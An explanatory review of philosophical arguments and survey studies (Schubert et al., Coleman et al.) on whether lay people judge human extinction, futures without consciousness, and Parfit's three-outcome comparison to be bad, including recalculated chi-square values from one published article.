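# Survey evidence on how people value futures without humans, without consciousness or without particular goods

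## What does it mean to say that a future would lack value?

Philosophers have long argued about what would make the distant future good or bad, and about whether the world would lose anything if nobody lived in it. Psychologists have only recently put such questions to the public. They describe possible futures to lay people, meaning participants not selected for expertise, and ask them for a judgment. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) wrote that nobody had yet studied how lay people reason about the ethics of human extinction.

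The futures in question are of three kinds. Some contain no humans. Others contain no consciousness, even if they are full of productive activity. In the rest, people or other minds have most of what anyone could want but lack one particular good, such as freedom or contact with reality.

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Consciousness is subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be a conscious creature or system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience.

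If humans died out and unconscious machines ran the world, that future would lack both humans and consciousness, but if conscious digital minds ran it, there would still be plenty of consciousness. Someone who dislikes the idea of "machines replacing us" might be objecting to the loss of humans or to the loss of consciousness, and a researcher can tell which only if the description states whether the machines are conscious.

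Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which in turn depends on what we value about humans. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Under definitions like these, machines that qualified could replace every living person without humanity going extinct. So two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may want quite different things.

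### Nobody to benefit, or one thing left out

The best-known picture of a future without consciousness comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a technologically advanced society full of complex structures, some more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any beings that are conscious or whose welfare matters morally. The society would be, in a sense, uninhabited. It would produce economic miracles with nobody there to enjoy them, and Bostrom calls it "A Disneyland with no children".

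The picture contains a factual claim and a claim about value. The factual claim is that intelligence and wealth could keep growing without any conscious experience, which no opinion survey can test. The claim about value is that all this wealth would be worth little or nothing if there were no one for whom it was good. People can reasonably disagree about this second claim, since anyone who thinks that a great painting or a scientific theory has worth in its own right, whether or not a mind ever enjoys it, should find some value in such a future.

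Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, makes a broader claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and his subject in this essay is what happens if the goals that shape the future inherit most of human values but not all of them. He argues that leaving out a single component could remove nearly all the worth of a future that had everything else, and he gives three examples:

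- A mind has almost all of human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind seeks the feelings that humans most enjoy but does not care whether anything outside corresponds to them. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found a perfect lover and helped a friend, and has done none of these things.
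- A mind values everything that humans value except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody savours them.

The last example is close to Bostrom's uninhabited society, and Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

He claims only that there is more than one component whose loss would destroy everything, not that this is true of every component. He also does not require the future to look human. If things go well, he says, the future looks like a galactic civilization of strange beings with incomprehensible projects. On his view, the absence of humans is therefore not a disaster in itself, provided that whoever comes next has inherited enough of what humans care about.

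Some readers rejected the evaluative part outright. One asked how a machine that had mastered space travel, fusion and the dismantling of planets could leave the universe "dull". The answer depends on whether achievement has value when nobody experiences it, which is also the question at issue in Bostrom's park. Another worry is that the argument proves too much. If a small difference in values can make a future worthless, the differences between two people might be enough, and each of us should expect to find a stranger's ideal future nearly worthless.

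### Sums and products

The fragility claim depends on how goods combine. On an additive view, a future's value is the sum of the contributions from each good, so losing one good removes only that good's contribution. On a multiplicative view, the value is the product of those contributions, so a future with none of one good is worth nothing, however much it has of the others.

Suppose a future scores 9 out of 10 for happiness, 9 for freedom and 0 for contact with reality. Adding the scores gives 18 out of a possible 30, which would make this a flawed but decent future, whereas multiplying them gives 0, which would mean it has no value.

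If a future's value is the product of many factors, the future can lose much of its value even when no good is entirely missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, given that humanity survives. They suggest treating value as such a product, which makes mostly-great futures rare. For example, if ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, their average is 90%, but their product is only about 35%. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* also concludes that a future must do very well on essentially every factor, because doing badly on any one is enough to lose most of the value.

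There are also mixed views. Someone might think that consciousness multiplies while everything else adds:

value = consciousness × (happiness + freedom + contact with reality)

On a mixed view, a future without consciousness has no value, while a future without freedom is only worse. Yudkowsky likewise accepts that only some losses would remove all value. This view may be closer to what many people believe than the view that every good is essential or the view that none is. Someone who sees no value in a world without consciousness therefore need not think that losing any other good would be as bad. To find out which goods people consider essential, researchers have to remove them one at a time and measure how far the ratings fall.

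Moorhouse and MacAskill consider mistakes that could undermine the value of a world even though everyone in it approves of it and gets most of what they want. If such mistakes are possible, a survey can establish what people value but not whether they are right.

### Three positions on extinction

Philosophers have described the possible answers in more detail for futures without humans. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) calls the study of the ethical and evaluative implications of human extinction "existential ethics". It distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which the species ends, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. The difference resembles that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The three positions that Torres distinguishes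 differ on the state that follows.

According to equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. If everybody freely decided to have no children and the species died out over the next 120 years, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in the outcome. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and regards violent extinction as unimaginably terrible because it would have so many victims.

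Further-loss views hold that the state of being extinct is a second source of badness. Theorists differ on what would be lost. Some point to the lives that would never begin. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Others mention unfinished work, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or the art and friendship that would vanish. These theorists think the loss would remain even if everyone consented to extinction. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

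Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than human survival, usually because of the suffering in human life or the harm humans do to other species. Almost all of them reject killing as a means. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the view, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by no longer having children.

These positions lead to different answers on some survey questions, but not all. Someone who holds any of the three can agree that it would be bad if a catastrophe killed everyone. This matters because most participants in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) said, when asked what they had pictured, that they had assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. Asking about a painless, voluntary extinction distinguishes the positions much better. The equivalence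 theorist should call it not bad, the further-loss theorist should call it bad, and most pro-extinctionists should welcome it.

Researchers can also ask which step is worse, from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people, or from there to one that kills everyone. Schubert and colleagues adapted this comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose the deaths of everyone alive count as 100 units of badness, and badness rises in proportion to deaths. The first step then adds 80 units, and the second adds 20 plus whatever a person assigns to the loss of the future. An equivalence theorist assigns nothing to that loss and must pick the first step. A further-loss theorist will pick the second only if they assign it more than 60 units. Someone who assigns it 40 therefore gives the same answer as an equivalence theorist, despite believing in a large further loss.

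A pro-extinctionist might count the empty future as a gain and rank the death of everyone as better than the death of 80%. Schubert and colleagues would not have asked such a person the question about the two steps, because they asked it only of participants who had ranked the death of everyone as the worst outcome.

### Four things that a survey can measure

Researchers can ask people whether an outcome is bad, how bad it is compared with another outcome, whether they would choose it, and whether they support a policy to prevent it. People can answer these questions differently without contradicting themselves, so their answers may not reflect a single underlying attitude.

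Asking only whether a future would be bad gives limited information about how people value it. Schubert and colleagues offered American participants a choice between "bad" and "not bad", along with a seven-point scale. Coleman and colleagues also allowed "neither good nor bad", which matters for people who think an empty world would have no value in either direction. Such people believe the future would lack value but may not call it bad. Others may call a future bad while thinking it only mildly bad, so the label alone doesn't show how bad they think it is. Schubert and colleagues found that a large majority of one sample called extinction bad, while in their general-public samples only a minority thought the last step to extinction was worse than the step before it. These findings are consistent, because a person can think extinction and the lesser catastrophe are both dreadful and see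 most of the horror in the deaths common to both.

People's choices between futures depend on more than how much value they see in each. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people which of two human histories they preferred. They found a preference for a longer history with fewer people alive at a time, for example a million people for 300,000 years, over a shorter, more populous one. A participant can have that preference and think both histories good. Choices are an even weaker guide to perceived value when the chooser has something at stake. A man might judge that a world of happy digital minds contains more good than ours, but refuse to bring it about because his children would have no place in it, or because he thinks nobody has the right to make such a choice for everyone else. A researcher would then learn about his loyalties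 or his views on rights from his refusal, but very little about how much value he sees in the digital world.

Support for a policy also depends on how likely the danger is, whether anyone can reduce it, and what else the money could buy. The wording of the question can change the apparent result a good deal. When Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 62.7% agreed. Another American sample, asked to rank it against seven other issues, put it on average below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

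## Do people think human extinction would be bad?

In surveys, between two thirds and four fifths of participants have said that human extinction would be bad. Some of the difference between surveys comes from how many answer options the researchers offered.

In their first study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. When the only options were "bad" and "not bad", 143 (78%) chose "bad". On scales from 1 to 7, participants felt strongly that extinction needs preventing (an average of 6.0) and leaned clearly towards saying that they had a moral obligation to prevent it (5.7).

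Coleman and colleagues asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. The results were as follows.

| Survey | Participants | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, US, July 2022 | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| Study 1b, China, February 2023 | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| Study 2, US, March 2024 | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

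The three sets of answers are very similar. Across all three, 42 of 579 people answered "good", and the Chinese sample had only three or four more such answers than it would have had at the American rates. The Chinese data are also rougher. Coleman and colleagues excluded 59 of their 202 Chinese recruits because they failed an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the first American survey. All three samples came from online panels, so the shares may not match those in either country as a whole.

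### Two options or three

Part of the drop from 78% to between 66% and 70% may come from differences between samples. With fewer than 200 participants, chance alone can move a share by six or seven percentage points in either direction. The third option probably contributed to the drop too.

If people answered literally, removing the middle answer wouldn't change the share who say "bad", because those who think extinction would be neither good nor bad would choose "not bad". But people may not answer so literally. "Not bad" can sound like mild approval, and someone who is torn or undecided may call extinction bad to avoid seeming relaxed about it. If the American samples are otherwise alike, roughly two in five of those who chose the middle answer would have to say "bad" without that option to raise the share from 66% or 69% to 78%.

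Study 2 allows a more direct comparison, because the same 251 people answered in two formats. Coleman and colleagues first asked them to choose between "good", "neither good nor bad" and "bad", and 166 chose "bad". They then asked how bad extinction would be, on a scale from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), and 185 people gave a rating above the midpoint of 4. At least 19 of those 185 had not chosen "bad" in the first question.

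They may have been careless, or they may have seen both terrible and good things in extinction, called it neutral on balance, and then reported how terrible the terrible things would be. The second question also steers people towards calling extinction bad. "How bad would it be?" assumes that it would be bad, six of the seven points on the scale are degrees of badness, and none lets people say that extinction would be good. So the average of 5.56 probably makes the sample look a little more unanimous than it was.

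Schubert and colleagues' seven-point scale gave almost the same average, 5.61, but it ran from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad". It therefore measures how sure people are as much as how bad they think extinction would be. Someone certain that extinction would be slightly bad could answer 7 on that scale and 2 or 3 on the other.

### The future that extinction would cut off

Schubert and colleagues also asked participants how good the future would be if humanity did not go extinct. The average answer was 4.48, where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better. Participants who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is strong for a survey of attitudes, and it means that expectations about the future statistically account for about a quarter of the variation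 in how people rated extinction.

We would expect this correlation if people regard extinction partly as the loss of a future, as further-loss theorists do. Someone who cared only about the suffering and death involved in going extinct would have less reason to care whether the following centuries were going to be good or bad. However, the correlation can't establish that expecting a better future makes people judge extinction more harshly. People who are fond of humanity may both expect more of it and mind its disappearance more. General optimism also correlated with harsher judgments of extinction, though more weakly (0.32), so it might explain some of the pattern. Schubert and colleagues tested the idea more directly in later experiments by describing a very good future to some participants.

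Participants in the same survey were also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. If it does, extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous number of happy people from existing. The average answer was 4.45, not far above the midpoint. Those who thought that a happy person improves the world were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, so most of the variation in attitudes to extinction must come from something else.

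A person can consistently be neutral about adding happy people and still want humanity to continue, and a number of philosophers hold both views. They might value things that only a continuing humanity can have, such as a history or a body of knowledge. Coleman and colleagues held the total number of people and their happiness constant and still found a preference for a longer human history, which suggests that people want humanity to continue for reasons other than adding happy people. They suspected that people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will go on for a long time, and they planned a second study to test this.

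### Why people think it would be bad

In the first of their American surveys, Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Participants rated each from 1 ("the very weakest reason") to 7 ("the very strongest reason"). Three reasons for thinking it bad received the strongest endorsement:

- Extinction would mean the loss of all human progress.
- It would mean failing in our duty to protect future generations.
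- It would cause pain to the people who died in it.

The first reason is about achievements and the third is about victims. The second is harder to classify because a duty to protect future generations could be a duty to make sure that they exist, or only a duty not to harm those who will exist anyway. If everyone alive today chose to have no children, they would break only the first of these duties, since there would be no future generation to harm. Participants could endorse the reason without deciding which duty they meant. They were also rating reasons that the researchers had written, and people asked for their own reasons may give different ones.

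Philosophers don't all accept these reasons. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She assesses them using contractualism, a family of theories on which an act is wrong if we could not justify it to the people it affects. She argues that only the last two reasons count, because an act can't wrong people who are never born or a civilization itself.

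Finneron-Burns asks what could make extinction *wrong*, while the survey participants judged whether it would be *bad*. The lay participants therefore don't necessarily disagree with her, even though their most strongly endorsed reasons included the loss of progress, which closely resembles the loss of civilization. A contractualist could agree that losing all science and music would be a great pity but deny that it wrongs anybody.

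In their second American survey, Coleman and colleagues asked how bad human extinction would be if it happened painfully and if it happened painlessly. Participants thought painful extinction would be worse, but on average they still considered painless extinction bad. So the pain doesn't explain a good deal of their opposition to extinction.

Objections to a painless catastrophe don't establish that most people are further-loss theorists. Such a catastrophe can still kill everyone alive, and nearly everyone thinks that killing people in their sleep is bad. An equivalence theorist can object to it because of the lives it cuts short. Only an extinction that was voluntary as well as painless would isolate the loss of the future. An average can also hide a minority who stop objecting once the pain is removed.

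### People who do not think it would be bad

In the three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 144 people said extinction would be neither good nor bad, more than three times as many as said it would be good. It is a mistake to combine the two groups as people who don't mind if humanity ends.

People could choose the middle answer for several reasons. Some may see an empty world as neutral, while others may think the losses to humans and the gains to other species roughly cancel out. Study 2 had no "don't know" option, so the middle answer was also the obvious choice for anyone who had no idea. The researchers defined extinction as no human being ever living again, which some religious participants might have thought could not really happen, or might have understood as the start of an afterlife.

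Less is known about why some people answered "good". The first American sample rated a list of reasons that included some for thinking extinction good, but only 12 people in that sample answered "good", which is too few to support any conclusion.

Philosophers and activists have offered reasons such people might have. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses our abysmal treatment of other animals as a reason to doubt that human survival is desirable. That treatment may also be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds if we shared the future with them and saw them mainly as tools. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions that the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has openly called for extinction as a positive outcome. It also lists motives that could lead people to want humanity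 destroyed, including justice for environmental harm and past genocides, an end to human suffering, the wish to give AI a fresh start without humanity's flaws, and a craving for power. The list is part of an imagined scenario and isn't based on interviews or survey data, so it doesn't show how common any of these motives is.

The nearest survey evidence on ecological motives comes from *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland*, which reports an online survey of 1,240 people in January 2022. The researchers classed 472 of them (38%) as antinatalists, by which they meant people who have no children and want none. In philosophy, the word instead refers to people who think it wrong or bad to bring people into existence. The antinatalists in the survey were twice as likely as the other respondents to regard climate change as a significant reason not to have a child. Fear of climate change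 also predicted being in this group after controlling for the other factors in the statistical model.

In a Polish survey, ecological worries went together with not wanting children, but this is very weak evidence of what people think about human extinction. A woman who decides against having a child because she fears what the climate will do to it is worried about that child's welfare, and may very much want humanity to survive. Other respondents were discouraged by fear of pregnancy complications or dissatisfaction with medical services, which have even less to do with whether the species should continue.

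Some of those who answer "good" may also have something other than extinction in mind. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on how beliefs about the end of the world affect people's responses to climate change and AI. Billet, a researcher quoted in LatestLY's *American apocalypse*, says that by "the end" some people mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilization, which sometimes leads to a utopia. Someone who expects a better world to follow has a reason to look forward to the end of this one. Coleman and colleagues guarded against this confusion in Study 2 by stating that no human being would ever live again, and 6.8% still called the outcome good.

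Better evidence may come from a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2028. According to ORI's *The End of the World*, the researchers start from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. They plan nationally representative surveys, experiments, focus groups and interviews. The interviews would be especially useful because an interviewer can ask someone who says "neither" what they mean.

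### A questionnaire for philosophers

In July 2021 Torres and Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee invited students and professors to complete an anonymous questionnaire of roughly 50 questions, through a notice on the philosophy news site Daily Nous titled *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* They wanted to know whether philosophers think extinction would be good, bad or neutral, and how far the answer depends on the circumstances, such as whether extinction is entirely voluntary or whether a new species of humans replaces us.

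The results do not seem to have been published. Torres's list of publications from 2025 contains no paper on them, so nobody can say how philosophers as a group compare with the public. Readers who commented under the notice found problems in the wording that also matter for surveys of the public.

The clearest problem was in item 14, "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." One commenter pointed out that this is ambiguous. Literally, it means that such a world would be good in absolute terms, or better than nothing. But most speakers would probably take it to mean that a world without humanity would be better than a world with humanity.

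Someone can accept either of these claims and reject the other. Let 0 be the value of nothing at all. Suppose one philosopher values a world with humans and other animals at 50 and a world with only the other animals at 10. She can agree with item 14 in its literal sense, though she thinks human extinction would be a great loss. A second philosopher thinks that life is mostly suffering and values the two worlds at −50 and −10. He can agree with item 14 in its comparative sense, because the world without humanity is less bad. Both tick "agree", although only the first wants humanity to survive. Torres accepted the point and promised to try to resolve the ambiguity.

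This objection applies less to Study 2 by Coleman and colleagues, who asked whether it would be good or bad if humanity *went* extinct. That wording describes a change, and people usually judge a change by comparing what follows with what would otherwise have happened. But "bad" could still refer to the catastrophe, to the empty world after it, or to both.

Torres also explained in the comments on Daily Nous that most of the questions were about what they called terminal extinction, in which the human population falls to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors. Other questions were about *Homo sapiens* turning into a new, posthuman species. The wording in Study 2 covers the first two conditions of terminal extinction but does not mention successors. Participants could therefore imagine that something else would replace us, although most pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone.

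Another item stated that a series of bad decisions and incompetent actions was a more likely cause of extinction than any single event. A commenter objected that someone who welcomed extinction might expect many events to contribute to it but still have to disagree with the item, because they would consider the decisions wise. The item combines a prediction with an evaluation, so a single answer can't show which one the respondent rejects.

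One philosopher complained that many questions required knowledge that nobody has, such as whether one outcome would contain more total well-being than another. He chose "neither agree nor disagree" for many of them, perhaps most. In his view, anyone who confidently says whether the world would be better without humans hasn't thought about it. If a trained philosopher uses the middle option to mean "I don't know", some of the 144 lay people who chose it probably did too.

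### A high priority until other priorities appear

People who call extinction bad also tend to say that society should do a lot about it. The first American sample that Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought that the world spends about 2% of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11% (both medians). In the same sample, 92.4% believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 62.7% agreed that reducing it should be the very highest priority.

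The 62.7% of participants who agreed that preventing human extinction should be the very highest priority probably did not mean it literally. Participants also estimated how likely extinction was this century and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority. The median estimate was 5%, and the median requirement was 30%. In total, 71.4% of participants required a higher likelihood than they estimated, which implies that extinction was not likely enough for preventing it to come first. The two groups add up to 134% of the sample, so at least a third of participants agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority but gave figures implying that it should not be. In China, the median estimate was 15%, the median requirement was 40%, and 64.3% of participants required a higher likelihood than they estimated.

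People can easily be inconsistent in this way when answering agree-or-disagree questions, because each question presents one worthy cause on its own, and disagreeing can feel like saying that the cause doesn't matter. Ranking forces people to place some causes below others. When the second American sample ranked eight issues, with 1 as the most important, extinction came sixth with an average rank of 5.32, just behind law and order (5.05) and far behind healthcare (2.63).

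However, sixth place doesn't describe individual opinions well, because people disagreed widely about extinction. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, was 2.73 for extinction, compared with 1.55 for healthcare. If equal numbers of people had put extinction in each of the eight places, its standard deviation would have been only about 2.3. The answers therefore bunched towards the ends of the list, with some people placing extinction at or near the top and others at or near the bottom. The public may contain one group that considers extinction among the most important issues and another that barely considers it an issue.

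The ranking also seems to conflict with an earlier result. Schubert and colleagues asked their first sample to compare funding for work on extinction risk with funding for other areas of government, such as education, healthcare and social security. The average answer was 5.43 out of 7, where anything above 4 favoured the work on extinction. The results may differ because Schubert and colleagues grouped the rival causes into a single comparison, whereas people who rank issues have to consider each rival separately. It is less plausible that their participants gave extinction a high priority because the survey had made them think about it, since the people in Study 2 had also just said whether extinction would be bad, how bad it would be and how likely it was, and on average they still ranked it below healthcare and education.

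Ignorance about the probabilities does not seem to be the main obstacle either. In two experiments, Coleman and colleagues shifted some of people's judgments about likelihood without changing how highly they prioritized prevention. The researchers suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about safeguarding humanity's future. Someone with those priorities can sincerely call extinction extremely bad and still want to fund hospitals first.

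## Do people think extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that some survive?

Most people call human extinction bad, but few think that losing the survivors of a catastrophe would be worse than the catastrophe itself. Schubert and colleagues asked British and American participants to compare the two losses. Among those who answered without further comment from the researchers, roughly four in five thought that the deaths of most people made a bigger difference than the deaths of the rest. The answers changed considerably when the researchers described the outcomes differently.

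The comparison comes from a passage near the end of a long book on ethics and personal identity. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers three outcomes:

1. Peace
2. A nuclear war in which 99% of people die
3. A nuclear war in which everyone dies

He assumes that each outcome is worse than the one before, and asks which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that some survive, but he thought the difference between that war and the death of everyone was "very much greater".

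Parfit's reason was the amount of history still to come. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, civilization so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Parfit expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and from people who care more about science, art and justice, since the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

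Equivalence theorists have a principled reason to choose the first difference. Parfit (2017) discusses principles that would support them, such as the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. He considered these principles deeply mistaken but conceded that they were not obviously so. Someone who holds them and chooses the first difference has not necessarily overlooked the future.

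### How much the future would have to be worth

Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" in the example with "no catastrophe" because they thought "peace" had pleasant associations of its own. They left the cause of the catastrophe open. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome, near-extinction, from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. They count a participant as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if the participant thinks the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction.

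In a world of 8 billion people, the two steps have these costs:

- first step: 6.4 billion lives
- second step: 1.6 billion lives + the lost future

The second step is therefore worse only if the lost future is worth more than 4.8 billion present lives. With the original 99%, it would have to be worth more than 7.84 billion, so lowering the figure to 80% made it easier to find extinction uniquely bad.

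A value of 4.8 billion lives is small compared with the number of people who might live. Schubert and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10^16 (ten million billion) human lives. On that estimate, a future life has to count for only about one two-millionth as much as a present life to make the second step worse. Probably few people do this sum and end up just short of the threshold. Those who choose the first step more likely give no weight to people who don't yet exist, aren't thinking about the future, or doubt that the survivors would have much of one.

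The doubt about survivors can change the answer even for someone who values the future enormously. Let *p* be the chance that humanity recovers after 80% of people die, and let *F* be the value of the future in billions of lives. Near-extinction then already costs part of the future, because humanity might never recover:

- first step: 6.4 + (1 − *p*) × *F*
- second step: 1.6 + *p* × *F*

If recovery is certain, *F* has to exceed 4.8 for the second step to be worse than the first. If the chance of recovery is 75%, *F* has to exceed 9.6. At 50% or below, the second step can't be worse, however valuable the future is, because the first step accounts for at least half of the expected loss of the future. Someone who shared all of Parfit's values could still choose the first step as worse if they thought that a world that had lost 80% of its people would probably never recover.

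Participants who read only the three outcomes had to decide for themselves whether humanity would recover. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the experiments, Schubert (2018) mentioned doubts about recovery as one possible explanation for their answers. The experiments did not measure those doubts.

### Five versions of the question

In their main experiment, Study 2a, Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the comparison. Everyone first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the 100% outcome last then said which of the two differences was greater "in terms of badness". Study 2b repeated this procedure with 855 Americans. In Study 2c, 196 students at the University of Oxford answered the first or the last version.

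The table gives the numbers who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who had given the expected ranking.

| Version | British public (2a) | American public (2b) | Oxford students (2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: the three bare outcomes | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | – |
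| Reminder of long-term consequences | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | – |
| Utopia follows if humanity survives | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) |

The control figures confirm Parfit's prediction about most people. They don't show how many people share his view that the second step is very much worse, because participants said only which step was worse. Some of the 23% may have seen little difference between the two steps.

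The researchers designed the zebra and sterilization versions to reduce the influence of the immediate harm on people's answers. They expected people to feel less strongly for individual zebras than for individual humans, and they chose zebras because losing the species would affect us little, unlike losing pigs or dogs. Among British participants, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 44%.

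This increase may be due to weaker sympathy for the victims, the way people usually think about wildlife, or both. Conservation campaigns have taught people to worry about species, and they have probably heard of animal populations that recovered after nearly going extinct. If they are more confident that zebras would recover than that humans would, the calculation above already predicts that more of them will choose the second step. Even so, most participants in both countries thought losing the first 80% of zebras was worse.

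In the sterilization version, the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. Nobody dies from it, so a much less valuable future is enough to make the second step worse. If becoming sterile is a tenth as bad as dying, for example, the threshold falls from 4.8 billion lives to 0.48 billion. This version is also the closest to extinction without violence, although nobody in it has consented.

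The results are less clear than for the other versions. The share rose by 23 percentage points in Britain and by 10 in the United States. The American increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). If sterilization had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large slightly more than one time in twenty. The American results are compatible with an increase of anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points, so they don't show that there was no effect. More surprisingly, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans still chose the first step when nobody was killed. They may have been thinking of the billions of existing people who would be denied children, which is also an immediate harm.

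The third change left the human deaths in place and added a reminder. The researchers asked participants, partly in bold type, to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences. They explained that humanity could still have a long future if most people died, but would have none if everybody was killed. This raised the share from 23% to 50% in Britain and from 19% to 39% in the United States.

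Schubert said in his talk that the reminder added no new information and only highlighted inferences people could have made themselves. That is nearly right. Participants could work out that dead people have no descendants, but they had no way to know that the survivors of an unspecified catastrophe would be able to recover. The researchers now told them that recovery was possible, which may have led some to change their answer.

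The utopia version had the largest effect. About three quarters of the British participants and two thirds of the Americans who read it found extinction uniquely bad. Participants read that without a catastrophe, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. If a catastrophe killed 80% of people, humanity would recover to its original size and then enjoy the same future. If it killed everyone, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

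Schubert called this "a very strong manipulation" and said it was not obvious that a weaker one would persuade as many people. The researchers also changed several things at once by promising a long and wonderful future, making recovery certain and mentioning the loss of human culture. No group read about a long future of ordinary quality, so the experiments can't separate the appeal of utopia from the effect of knowing that humanity would recover and last. They also don't show which features of the utopia people valued.

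The 50 British and 52 American participants who still chose the first step had just read about the future that extinction would destroy, and doubts about recovery were no longer a good reason for their answer. Some may have read carelessly or not believed the description. Others may think that we owe more to people who exist than to people who might exist, however happy they would be.

### The people who never got the second question

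Schubert and colleagues left people out of the comparison if they had not given the expected ranking. This removed 44 of 257 people from the British control group, 55 of 248 from the group that read the reminder and 33 of 248 from the utopia group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable once different kinds of people are excluded from each.

How much this matters depends on what those people would have answered. Someone who thinks it is better for everyone to die than for 80% to die can hardly think that the step from 80% to everyone is the worse one. If we count everyone with an unexpected ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who do find it uniquely bad is 19% in the control group, 39% after the reminder and 67% in the utopia condition. The effects are about as large as before.

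The effect of the reminder would practically disappear if all 44 people left out of the control group had found extinction uniquely bad and none of the 55 left out of the reminder group had. The shares who found it uniquely bad would then be 37% in the control group and 39% in the reminder group. That combination is very unlikely, and even then the effect of utopia would remain large, at 67% against 37% in the control group.

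When an audience member at his talk asked about the people who gave unexpected rankings, Schubert advised against reading much into them, since online surveys always produce some answers that are hard to understand. This is less convincing for the Oxford students. About a third of their control group (34 of 99) gave an unexpected ranking, compared with 15 of 97 in the utopia group. Careless answers should be about equally common in two randomly assigned groups, and a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. Some students may have judged that a devastated world with 1.6 billion survivors would be worse than an empty one, and fewer in the utopia group may have thought so because they had read that the survivors would rebuild and flourish.

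### Misprinted statistics and missing replications

The published article also has some errors in its statistics for Study 2a. Schubert and colleagues compared the groups with a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts differ from those expected if the version made no difference. For these comparisons, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. The printed counts give the following values.

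| Version compared with the control | Value in the article | Value from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 8.82 | 20.10 |
| Sterilization | 23.83 | 23.83 |
| Reminder | 29.90 | 30.30 |
| Utopia | 30.30 | 119.33 |

The recalculation uses Yates's correction, a small adjustment for two-by-two tables, because it reproduces the printed values that are correct. The three wrong values look like copying mistakes, since each is correct for another comparison. The value printed for zebras belongs to the American study. The value printed for the reminder belongs to the comparison between utopia and the reminder, and the value printed for utopia belongs to the comparison between the reminder and the control. All the British effects remain significant, and the zebra and utopia effects are much stronger than the printed values imply.

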